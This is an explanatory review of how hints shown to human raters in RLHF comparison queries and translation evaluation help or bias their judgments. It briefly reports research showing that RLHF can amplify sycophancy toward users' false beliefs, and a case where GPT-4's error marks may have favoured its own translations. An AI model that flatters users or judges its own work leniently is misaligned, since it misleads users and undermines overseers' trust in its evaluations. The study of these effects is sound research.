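# Does telling raters what differs between two outputs improve or bias their judgments?

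## Comparison queries, and what counts as a better or a biased judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, using people's opinions of what the models write. In a comparison query, the basic unit of RLHF, a rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. The recorded pick is called a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels for training and also use comparison queries to evaluate finished models. Long answers are hard to compare, so developers can add hints to the screen, such as coloured marks where the answers differ, a list of qualities to score, or a paragraph of analysis by another AI. A hint may help raters notice an error they would have missed, but may also lead them to give weight to whatever it happens to point at, and the label doesn't show which effect it had.

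### From a pick to a reward score

Developers use preference labels to fit a reward model, a program that assigns each answer a single number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual version from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests in which every item has a hidden strength. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

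Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting means adjusting the program to make the raters' picks as probable as possible under this formula (in practice, minimising the average of −log P for the chosen answer). Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

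Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative shown. Raters often record how strongly they prefer it on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to A or B before training. The training data omits the rater's reason. If a hint swayed the rater, the reward model is still trained to predict the resulting choice from the text of the two answers.

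Random errors do limited damage here. Suppose 70% of raters would prefer A and one label in ten flips by accident. The recorded share preferring A falls to 66% and the fitted gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but A stays ahead, and more labels make its lead clearer.

Collecting more labels does not correct a shift that raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate the effect of stress among raters, which they offer as an untested hypothesis, but the same arithmetic applies to any cause, including hints. If a fraction f of the labels come from conditions that shift the preference by δ, the recorded preference shifts by f × δ. For a pair on which raters would otherwise split evenly, a 15-point shift in a fifth of the labels moves the recorded preference from 50% to 53% and the fitted gap from zero to about 0.12. A larger dataset only estimates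 that 53% more precisely. Raters who lean the same way also tend to agree with one another, so a quality check based on agreement does not filter them out.

Training can amplify even a gap of 0.12. Developers train the chatbot to raise its score, subject to a penalty for straying from its starting point. In the idealised version of that training, the odds of the favoured answer grow by a factor of exp(gap ÷ penalty strength), which is more than threefold for this gap if the penalty strength is 0.1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when one such lean, towards answers that endorse a user's false belief, becomes a reward gap that training amplifies. Their proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels would not remove the gap. They also scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt with public reward models, and the agreeing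 answers had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

The effect of labeling errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public dataset after flipping some of its labels. In the smaller of two models, flipping 30% of labels on the clearest pairs reversed 23% of the model's preferences. The same number of flips on the closest pairs reversed 40%, nearly as many as completely uninformative labels did (44%). One would also expect a hint to sway raters most easily on close pairs.

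### Kinds of hint

For example, a user asks when people first walked on the Moon and what they did there. Answer A is warm and detailed but dates the landing to July 1968. Answer B is two dry sentences with the right date, July 1969. A developer could add any of the following to the comparison query, listed from least to most directive.

| Hint | What the rater sees beside the pair |
|---|---|
| Highlighting | "1968" and "1969" in colour, without comment |
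| Rubric | Boxes for accuracy, completeness and tone, to fill in for each answer |
| Quoted evidence | A line from an encyclopedia giving the date as 20 July 1969 |
| Critique | "Answer A has the wrong year." |
| Explanation with a verdict | "B is better, because A has the wrong year." |

Each successive type of help leaves the rater less to do. When differences are only highlighted, the rater still has to check the facts and weigh the differences. Evidence settles the facts, but the rater still has to decide how much an error such as a wrong year matters. Experiments on fact-checking assistants test this difference directly. When given a verdict, the rater only has to decide whether to accept it.

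This order is rough. Highlighting only the two years steers a rater towards accuracy about as firmly as a critique would, while a rubric with four boxes for style and one for facts steers the rater towards style. A hint can also be true but one-sided, as when a critique lists A's mistake but omits how little B tells the user.

### Framing, priming, anchoring and reliance

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how the same facts or question are presented. In the classic example, people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this example to RLHF. In the Moon pair, a note that nine of A's ten facts are right may well help A more than a note that one of the ten is wrong.

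Psychologists use "priming" broadly, but the useful sense for rating tasks is a shift in a judgment caused by what the rater saw just before it. Suppose the previous pair carried a warning about invented dates. The rater is then still paying attention to dates when judging the Moon pair, and picks B. If the warning had been about curt replies, the same rater might have picked A, even though the current screen would be the same.

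Anchoring means staying too close to a value or verdict that one saw before forming one's own judgment. Suppose a rater first sees an AI's scores, 9 for answer A and 5 for answer B. The rater then reads both answers, notices the wrong year in A, and scores them 7 and 6. Without seeing the AI's scores, the rater would have given A a 4, so the correction from 9 to 7 was in the right direction but too small.

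Over-reliance is following a wrong hint when one would have done better without it. For example, a rater who would have correctly chosen B picks A instead because the hint was a verdict favouring A for its detail. Under-reliance is failing to use a correct hint, as when a rater ignores a verdict in favour of B because they like A's tone. These two terms describe outcomes, whereas framing, priming and anchoring describe causes, so anchoring on an AI's scores can produce over-reliance. A framing effect can also occur when neither answer is better, in which case the term over-reliance doesn't apply.

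To count over-reliance, researchers need some idea of what the rater would have done alone. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme from earlier work: record a first answer, show the advice, and record a final answer. Switching from a right first answer to follow wrong advice counts as over-reliance. If the first answer matches the advice, the scheme can't show whether the person relied on the advice or simply agreed with it. For experiments that never ask for a first answer, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a separate, unaided group to estimate how many people would have disagreed with the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, define over-reliance more broadly as any acceptance of incorrect advice, including by people who would have been wrong anyway.

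### Accuracy, agreement and reflection

Whether a hint improved a judgment depends on the standard used to assess it. Accuracy is the share of preference labels that match a reference label, which is the answer the experimenters treat as correct. If raters are asked which Moon answer is more accurate, the reference label is B, and few people would disagree. But if they are asked which answer is better, someone who already knows the year might reasonably prefer A.

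Agreement, the rate at which raters give the same judgment, needs no reference label and is easy to compute, which partly explains its popularity. But it can rise without accuracy rising. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and two AI models compare research ideas. The AI raters gave exactly the same verdict 82.0% of the time and the human raters 44.0%. This gap doesn't show that the AI raters were more accurate, since two models can share a mistake. The human raters directly contradicted each other in only 10% of cases, and their other mismatches involved ties. If every rater followed the same hint, agreement would be perfect even if the hint was wrong, and a majority vote would not correct the resulting errors.

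The remaining standard is whether a judgment matches what the rater would prefer after full reflection, with the facts checked and both answers understood. Developers arguably want preference labels to record that preference, but nobody can observe it directly.

Even so, that measure matters most on questions of taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. No reference label exists for such a pair, so accuracy can't be measured. Agreement can, but two raters who like different lengths can disagree without either being wrong.

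Researchers can test whether a rater's judgments are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, and reversing the order of presentation. A judgment that flips under these changes was probably never settled. In one dataset, they found a rater who scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 16.7% of ratings on prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, and the researchers acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier. They also acknowledge that consistency is limited as a test, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every check while measuring something other than what the developer had in mind.

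Pairwise judgments of taste are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to their own past questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that if raters judge a pair, receive a hint and then change a fifth of their answers, some of those changes might have happened without the hint. To measure how many, an experiment needs a control group that judges the pairs twice without a hint.

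Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker check than it seems. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers, then on some trials secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 such trials, and some praised features that only the rejected answer had. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) came closer to prompting reflection by asking raters, after a detailed analysis of a text, whether they would have liked to adjust their ranking. The question is sensible, but the analysis may itself act as a hint.

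Raters may not have an unaided preference that a judgment could be faithful to. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats preference labels as something like survey answers, which reflect both what people want and the interface used to collect them. If so, a screen without hints also influences raters, drawing them towards whatever they notice first, perhaps length or a confident tone. A difference between hinted and unhinted judgments therefore shows influence, but calling that influence a bias takes a further argument, based on a reference label or a consistency test.

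### When hints help on average

Where a reference label does exist, a short formula gives the net effect. Let q be the share of hints that are right. For a verdict, "right" means naming the correct answer; for highlighting, it means marking the thing that decides the question. Then

aided accuracy = q × (accuracy when the hint is right) + (1 − q) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

Suppose raters score 70% unaided, 85% with a right hint and 50% with a wrong one. A right hint raises accuracy by 15 points and a wrong one lowers it by 20, so hints improve accuracy overall only when q, the share of hints that are right, exceeds 20 / (15 + 20), or about 57%. Accuracy rises to 78% if 80% of hints are right, but falls to 67.5% if only half are.

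The fair way to measure over-reliance is to compare raters given wrong hints with unaided raters on the same pairs. The 20-point drop instead compares 50% accuracy with wrong hints to the 70% that unaided raters score overall. Pairs the helper gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, so unaided raters would often score below 70% on them. If they scored only 55%, a wrong hint would lower accuracy by five points, and the 20-point figure would overstate over-reliance fourfold.

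How often raters follow hints is a poor measure of how well they use them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers people who follow an AI's advice 66.7% of the time when the AI is right 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they reject only good advice, to 100%, if they reject only the bad advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates reliance loss, which comes from following advice too often or too rarely overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. An interface that makes people more sceptical of all advice changes how often they follow it, but may not change how well they distinguish good advice from bad.

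Average accuracy can also improve while the labels become more biased. With 80 right hints on 100 pairs and the accuracies above, errors fall from 30 to 22. Suppose 15 of the 30 unaided errors favoured the longer answer and 15 the shorter, and that the helper's wrong hints all favour the longer one. Ten of the 22 remaining errors then come from wrong hints and favour the longer answer. If the other twelve split evenly, 16 errors favour the longer answer and 6 the shorter. A reward model fitted to these more accurate labels will learn a bias towards longer answers that was absent from the unaided errors.

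## Splitting two answers into linked claims

Most experiments on hints use other tasks, but Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a hint on comparison queries in *DxHF*. Their interface, also called DxHF, breaks both answers into short statements and draws lines between matching ones. It doesn't state which answer is better or which statements are true, so it counts as highlighting in the earlier list of hints. It intervenes more than simple highlighting, though, because software determines what counts as a statement, which statements stand out and which are linked.

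### How the interface works

The software cuts each answer into sentences, then uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to split each sentence into claims with one piece of information each. For example, "The astronauts landed in July 1969 and collected rocks" would become "The astronauts landed in July 1969" and "The astronauts collected rocks". The model is instructed to reuse the original words, though it sometimes changes a few.

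A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the user's question, regardless of whether the claim is true. The higher the score, the darker the claim appears on screen, from pale grey for a marginal claim to near black for a relevant one. In the Moon example from the previous section, "The landing was in July 1968" would appear dark despite the wrong year, because it answers the question directly.

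The software then looks for claims in the two answers that mean roughly the same thing. It converts each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and joins two claims with a line if their lists are similar enough. GPT-4o labels each line with a keyword, such as "landing date". When the rater points at a keyword, the software highlights both claims and the passages they came from. The two full answers stay at the sides of the screen, and the rater can hide the claims and read only the answers.

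A rater comparing two answers in plain text has to remember one while reading the other and find the matching passages unaided. DxHF does some of this work for the rater. Shi and colleagues also drew on research from the 1970s that found people often judge more accurately when they break a question into parts, especially if they are unsure of the answer.

### The main study

Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person judged five pairs with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side display, choosing the more helpful answer and rating their certainty from 1 to 5. With DxHF, 66.3% of choices matched the reference labels, compared with 61.6% with plain text (p = 0.03), a gain of about 38 matches over the 800 choices made with each interface.

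Raters took 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF, so some of the gain may come from the extra time rather than the display. The study had no group that spent an extra 18 seconds reading plain text, which would have tested this. Some participants also found the extra material distracting on simple questions and preferred the plain display for those.

The study used only ten pairs. Shi and colleagues took them from a public dataset after removing short answers, pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. The length limit kept a preference for long answers from dominating the result, but it also means the study can't show how DxHF affects that preference. A longer answer usually yields a longer list of claims, which might make it look more thorough or might reveal how many of its claims are irrelevant.

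The p-value accounts for how the result might vary with different people, but not with different pairs. If each pair appeared equally often in both interfaces, a rise of 47 points on one pair and no change on the other nine would produce the same average gain. Shi and colleagues varied which interface came first, but don't describe how they divided the pairs between the interfaces. An uneven division could have given DxHF easier pairs.

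They report a larger gain, 6.4 points, after excluding people who gave the top certainty rating, which left 138 participants. They conclude that DxHF helps uncertain raters most. But participants rated their certainty during the study, and some said DxHF made them more confident, so the interface may have affected which participants or judgments remained in the analysis.

How much this matters depends on what they excluded, which their description doesn't make clear. If they dropped 22 whole participants, we can infer from the two reported gains that those 22 did about six points worse with DxHF. That figure would rest on only 110 choices per interface and could easily be due to chance. If they dropped individual choices instead, the remaining choices could show a gain even if overall accuracy was the same under both interfaces. Suppose 60 of 100 choices match under each interface, and raters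 are fully certain of 20. With plain text, 15 of those 20 match, leaving 45 matches among the other 80 choices, or 56.3%. With DxHF, raters are certain about more wrong answers and only 10 of the 20 match, leaving 50 of 80, or 62.5%, which is about six points higher.

### Accuracy as agreement with one earlier rater

The reference labels come from the AI company Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Each label records one person's choice, although Shi and colleagues describe the labels as the most popular votes. Bai, Jones and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked one. On a sample of these comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The DxHF raters, at 61.6% and 66.3%,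 therefore matched the labels about as often as the researchers did. Raters in Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues' *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) agreed with one another 73–77% of the time on other data.

Other work also suggests many of the labels are doubtful. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a reward model whose preferences, after training on HH-RLHF, still conflicted with 25% of the dataset's labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used an AI model to check the 8,500 most suspicious records, about 5% of the training data, and identified 3,873 as flawed. In some, the rater had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

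Purely random errors in the labels would make DxHF look less useful than it is. Let c be the share of reference labels that are right, and a the share of a rater's choices that are right. The rater matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

So the measured gain equals (2c − 1) × the true gain, where c is the share of labels that are right. If 80% of the labels are right, the measured gain of 4.7 points corresponds to a true gain of 7.8 points.

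That correction assumes that raters and labels go wrong independently, but they may well share mistakes. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. If DxHF printed "You can read more at this address" as a dark, relevant-looking claim, more raters might pick that reply, which would raise the study's measured accuracy.

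On questions of taste, the label may only show which answer one person liked. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a different dataset with several raters per pair and found that they disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs, after setting aside cases where everyone was close to indifferent. For pairs like these, matching one earlier rater's choice is weak evidence of quality. Shi and colleagues also note that DxHF made raters' choices less variable and closer to the consensus, which they count as an advantage. However, raters would also converge if they all followed the same misleading emphasis.

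### Links, shading and simulated raters

To find out which features mattered, Shi and colleagues gave 36 new participants three comparisons with each of three versions.

| Version | Matched the reference label | Usefulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% | 4.31 |
| Without links | 65.7% | 3.94 |
| Without relevance shading | 63.0% | 3.81 |

Each percentage is out of 108 choices, so they correspond to 72, 71 and 68 matches. There was one fewer match without the links and four fewer without the shading. Differences this small are not evidence that either feature improves accuracy. Participants rated the full version as more useful, by a statistically significant margin, but people can like a feature that doesn't improve their choices. Nobody in this test used plain text, so the test also can't show what splitting the answers into claims contributes by itself.

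In the simulation, GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of either the full answers or their separate claims for 50 pairs of answers. Shi and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into simulated raters' choices, multiplying the gap between the two scores by a number β. At β = 0 the simulated rater guesses, and as β rises it picks the higher-scoring answer more reliably. Splitting the answers into claims generally improved accuracy, and every version of the split did so when β was below 2. The version that used both relevance and links worked best.

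The way the scores were combined could explain part of that advantage. Shi and colleagues write that they averaged the claims' scores, but their formula adds them. Suppose GPT-4o scores the better answer 0.8 and the worse one 0.7. With β = 1, the simulated rater picks the better answer 52% of the time. If each answer has eight claims with those scores, the sums are 6.4 and 5.6, and the rater picks the better answer 69% of the time. The extra claims add no information about which answer is better, but the larger gap makes the rater's choices less random. Adding also favours answers with more claims, and the version with links counts linked claims a second time. If the simulation followed the formula, its results are weak evidence about how people read.

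### Differences that line up

Psychologists have a reason to expect links to change what raters weigh. A dog barks and a cat meows, so they differ on a shared dimension, the sound they make. Psychologists call this an alignable difference. A dog also fetches, but a cat has no counterpart to fetching, so that difference is nonalignable. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) reviewed evidence in *Comparison and choice* that the weight people give to a feature depends on what they are comparing. They mention résumés, where one job applicant may list teaching ratings and another may not.

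In *Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice*, Lindemann and Markman (1996) tested whether people neglect nonalignable differences even when they matter. They described pairs of fictitious colleges in which two topics, such as housing, appeared in both descriptions, while two other facts appeared in only one. The same sentences served as matched facts in some versions of the materials and unmatched facts in others, so their content couldn't explain the result. Participants chose a college for an imaginary younger sibling. One group of 32 wrote down their reasons afterwards, and another of 24 thought aloud while choosing.

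People mentioned matched facts more often than unmatched ones, averaging 2.94 mentions to 1.81 per person in writing and 5.96 to 3.66 when thinking aloud. The importance of the facts did little to offset this. People thinking aloud mentioned the less important matched facts 2.92 times on average and the more important unmatched ones 1.58 times. One participant called two colleges "just really similar" without mentioning that one had an excellent academic reputation and the other strongly emphasized teaching.

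A separate rating task suggests why. People rated a statement more favourably when they saw it without a counterpart, and distinguished less sharply between good and neutral facts. People can't easily judge how good "some single rooms for seniors" is without knowing what another college offers. Lindemann and Markman counted what people mentioned but didn't analyse which college people chose, so the experiment doesn't measure how many decisions the tendency changed. Their "important" and "unimportant" facts were also fairly close in rated importance.

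Now take a new version of the Moon question. Both answers give the right date, and A adds a false detail about how long the astronauts stayed. (They were on the surface for less than a day.)

| Claim in answer A | Linked claim in answer B | Keyword |
|---|---|---|
| The landing was in July 1969 | Astronauts landed in July 1969 | Landing date |
| They collected rocks | They gathered rock samples | Rocks |
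| They planted a flag | They put up an American flag | Flag |
| They stayed on the surface for three days | None | None |

A rater who follows the lines finds three matches and no conflict. The only error is in the row without a line, which the shading may also make paler because the user didn't ask about the length of the stay. The rater could easily call the facts equal and pick A for its extra detail. If B had said "They stayed for 21 hours", a line would have exposed the conflict. Linking would help in the same way in the original pair, where A said 1968 and B said 1969.

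People favour matched facts even without lines linking them, so DxHF may not make this tendency worse. Lines could free up time for the unmatched claims, and an experienced rater might learn to treat a missing line as a warning. The evaluations don't settle this, because they didn't separate pairs whose key difference was linked from pairs where it wasn't. Testing on HH-RLHF also favours links. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that it has far more pairs of similar answers than other preference datasets, and similar things have more alignable differences. Two answers from very different systems would leave more claims unmatched.

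Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF might introduce a bias through the language model that selects the highlighted points. They reply that the claims stay faithful to the original and keep its order, and that raters can always read the full text or switch the additions off. The first reply addresses distortion but not emphasis, because the shading can draw attention to the wrong claims even when every claim is faithful. Faithfulness isn't guaranteed either. In an example from their own instructions to GPT-4o, a sentence that begins "That's why the driver needs to be paying attention" becomes the claim "driver needs to be paying attention", which loses the connection to the reason given before it.

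Access to the full text is a better safeguard, provided that raters use it. One participant warned that the analysis could mislead someone who didn't also read the whole text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style. In the first Moon pair, for example, A would lose most of its warmth once the software had split it into single facts. A later overview, *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026), suggests that future interfaces could also mark potential problems in an answer, which would steer raters more than shading by relevance does.

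### Highlighting that is wrong or doesn't help

No condition in the DxHF studies used deliberately wrong shading or links. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested unhelpful highlighting on a simpler task in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*. Their 1,337 crowdworkers answered yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a study used technology for social interaction or whether a product review was about a book. Depending on the group, the highlighting was useful on none, a third, two thirds or all of the texts. Another group saw no highlighting.

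Even when all the highlighting was useful, it didn't significantly improve accuracy over plain text, though it often saved time. In a follow-up with longer pages, it cut the median decision time by 44%. On the book reviews, workers who got useful highlights on only a third of the texts were significantly less accurate than those who got plain text. They were also slower than workers whose highlights were all useless, perhaps because the second group soon learned to ignore them. Highlights that are sometimes useful are harder to ignore, and the software behind DxHF probably makes occasional mistakes of this kind.

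Automatic highlighting also tended to mark something even where no relevant passage existed. Across the methods and tasks that Ramírez and colleagues tried, only 18–62% of the automatic highlights were useful. Current models would surely do better than their 2019 software, but a rater would still need to know how often the highlights are wrong.

*LongEval* (2023) is closer to DxHF because it tested links between two texts. Raters checked single statements from a summary against a long story, and the interface highlighted sentences in the story that seemed to support each statement. Accuracy was 93% without highlighting and 92% with it. It stayed at 92% when the researchers picked the sentences by hand, so poor software doesn't explain the lack of improvement. Accuracy was already too high to improve much, but the highlights did speed up the first few statements, before raters knew the story.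 Raters found the highlights less useful when the story didn't support a statement, since they then had to search the whole text themselves, much like a DxHF rater facing a claim with no linking line.

The same researchers found a clearer benefit from splitting the text. When raters judged a summary piece by piece instead of giving it one overall score, the average spread between their scores fell from 14.0 to 7.8 points out of 100. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. The raters agreed more closely, but there were no reference labels to show whether their scores also became more accurate.

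Links can help people understand a text, which may be why DxHF's users liked them. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), readers scored higher on a quiz about a research paper when a tool linked the paper's related parts, with no sign that they needed more time. *AbstractExplorer* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing many research abstracts. In an eye-tracking test with 24 people, its highlighting, ordering and alignment worked best together. But one researcher who saw early designs was unsure about agreeing with someone else's classification of what was important. Neither study asked people to choose the better of two texts.

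Designers could also draw attention to what the links leave out. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, built a display that can highlight words unique to one AI output as well as passages that several share. In the Moon table, it could mark "three days", but it would mark a true detail the same way. Raters could also do the marking themselves. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they highlight passages they like or dislike in both answers and give reasons before choosing an answer. This prevents a helper's selection from steering them, but a rater who doesn't notice the false claim won't mark it.

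## Marking likely errors before the rater reads

DxHF links and shades claims without marking any of them as wrong. Researchers who evaluate machine translation have gone further and let an AI mark likely errors before a person starts reading. Their raters usually score one translation at a time, so the results apply only indirectly to comparison queries. But unlike most preference data, the same texts also have ratings from experts who saw no AI marks.

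### How raters mark and score a translation

Many translation evaluations use error span annotation, which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Error Span Annotation*. The rater sees a source text and its translation in short segments and marks every stretch of the translation that contains an error. The rater labels each error as minor, such as clumsy style, or major, such as a changed meaning. A special tag marks omissions. The rater then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. In one example, the German version of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses a verb that means putting something in rather than going in. The rater marked the verb and gave the segment 70.

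WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, used this method in 2025 for all but two of the language pairs that people rated (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

Marking errors before scoring is a deliberate form of priming, because the rater sees the errors when choosing a score. Kocmi and colleagues also tried calculating the score from the marks, deducting five points for a major error and one for a minor error. The raters' own scores ranked the translation systems more like an independent expert panel did than the calculated scores did. Deductions also penalise length, because repeating a text doubles the points lost for the same mistakes. A rater who only counted the marks on two chatbot answers of different lengths would have the same problem.

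When an AI marks likely errors first, the rater edits a list of suspected errors instead of compiling one. Each mark labels something as wrong and rates how serious it is, which the highlighting in DxHF doesn't do, but unlike a written critique, it doesn't include a reason.

### What the AI marks changed

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark the errors. They chose a tool that tends to mark too much, reasoning that people can delete a false mark faster than they can find a missed error. Raters could delete, move or add marks and change their severity, and then chose a score without a suggestion from the AI.

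The team hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, to rate 13 sets of English-to-German translations, 12 by machines and one by a person. Each set covered the same 207 segments, which averaged 18 words.

| Measure | Unaided | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Mean score (0–100) | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
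| Agreement between raters on scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Agreement of raters with their own scores two months later | 0.222 | 0.486 |

The agreement figures are rank correlations. A value of 1 means two sets of scores put the segments in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

The time per marked error fell by more than half, mainly because the AI supplied so many of the marks. The AI marked 1.51 errors per segment on its own, and there were 1.63 after the raters edited its marks. The time per segment, which determines what an evaluation costs, fell by only about 10%.

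The two columns also seem to compare different people in separate rating campaigns, because the unaided figures are identical to those that Kocmi and colleagues report for a group of eight bilingual speakers. A second unaided group, of ten translators, marked 1.00 errors per segment, more than twice as many as the first group, and gave a mean score of 84.5. Part of the rise to 1.63 could therefore come from the choice of raters.

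The fall in scores is harder to explain that way, since the aided raters' score of 76.7 is lower than those of both unaided groups. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the AI marks lowered the scores by drawing raters' attention to each translation's errors.

### Whether the lower scores were better

Unaided raters miss many errors. The expert panel that WMT had hired for the same translations marked 3.37 errors per segment. In Kocmi and colleagues' comparison, the experts' marks covered 93% of the first unaided group's marks, while that group's marks covered only 29% of the experts'. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators went over translations that WMT's raters had already marked, and WMT's marks covered 21% of the errors the translators found. A hint that makes raters mark more errors and give lower scores could therefore be correcting their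 judgments.

The best evidence that the AI marks improved the raters' judgments is that, segment by segment, the aided raters' scores correlated more closely with the expert panel's ratings than the unaided raters' scores did. The experts never saw the marks, so the closer match can't be due to both groups seeing the same hints. But a correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so it can't show whether 76.7 is a fairer average than 81.8.

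The overall level of the scores doesn't matter much when choosing between translations. If the marks lowered every translation's score by five points, the ranking would stay the same. The marks would distort comparisons if they fell more heavily on some systems' translations than on equally good translations from other systems.

One result suggests that this happened. One of the competing systems used GPT-4 to translate, and the aided raters ranked it first. It also ranked first by GPT-4's marks alone, but the expert panel had put the human translation clearly first. A model may well fail to mark its own typical mistakes, or may mark unfamiliar phrasing in other systems' work as errors.

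This doesn't prove bias, because the human translation also lost first place in an older evaluation where people gave scores without marking errors or using AI help. A proper test would have given some raters marks from an unrelated model, to see whether the GPT-4 system kept its lead. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest combining marks from two different models. The same problem could arise with chatbots if a developer used its own model to mark errors in both its own chatbot's answers and a rival's. The rival's answers could get more marks for the same number of mistakes.

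### Testing for blind acceptance

Zouhar and colleagues concluded that automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's suggestions, was low. They first checked whether raters grew careless, and found that raters edited as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning. This suggests that raters didn't come to rely on the AI more over time, but they could have relied on it too much from the start.

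They therefore planted errors by replacing part of the translation with random words in 12 of every 100 segments, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." The AI marks on these segments covered only the original errors, not the random words. Each rater also saw the undamaged version elsewhere in the task.

| Check | Unaided | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
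| Marked more errors in the damaged version | 54% | 61% |
| Gave the damaged version a lower score | 86% | 76% |

Zouhar and colleagues report overall pass rates of 65% for unaided raters and 69% for aided raters, averaged over three checks. On the individual checks, aided raters marked the planted error more often but were less likely to score the damaged translation below the intact one.

The last row matters most for comparison queries. A pair of an intact translation and a damaged copy has an obvious reference label, and a rater's scores for the two imply a preference. The implied preference was right 86% of the time for unaided raters and 76% for aided raters. The AI marks on the intact version may explain some of this gap. Both groups gave the damaged versions 52.6 on average, but aided raters gave the intact versions 75.8 and unaided raters 79.5, so the aided raters' scores for the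 two versions were closer together. Differences between the two groups of raters could also explain some of the gap in accuracy.

Planted errors also led raters to accept fewer of the AI's marks, from 84% in the document just before a planted error to 73% in the document just after. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that raters noticed the AI's mistakes, which seems right. It is less clear whether this improved their judgments, because they responded to an error the AI had missed by rejecting more of what it did mark, perhaps good and bad marks alike.

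Raters may be influenced more by the absence of AI marks than by the marks themselves. The AI found no errors in 23.8% of segments, and raters added none in 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the AI rarely misses errors and that evaluators could skip such segments, which would save up to 24% of the budget. Skipping them reversed the order of only one pair of systems in their data. However, the raters who added no errors had already seen that the AI marked none. A fairer check would show the same segments to raters who don't know what the AI found.

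These checks show that the raters kept reading and often overruled the AI. The marks could still have biased the scores, since a rater can inspect every mark carefully and yet judge a translation more harshly for having them. Random words are also easy to spot, so a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning would be a harder test.

### False marks that experts kept

An AI can also mark an error that doesn't exist. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MQM Re-Annotation*, with 18 professional translators who regularly mark errors. The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which also requires a category for each error, such as grammar or mistranslation. They edited their own marks, a colleague's or those of one of two AI systems, without being told whose they were.

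For one document in each language pair, the researchers added false marks. They randomly picked one or two words that none of three earlier raters had marked and labeled them as major errors.

| What raters did with false marks | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept unchanged (mean) | 12.8% | 24.8% |
| Kept unchanged (median rater) | 8.8% | 13.5% |

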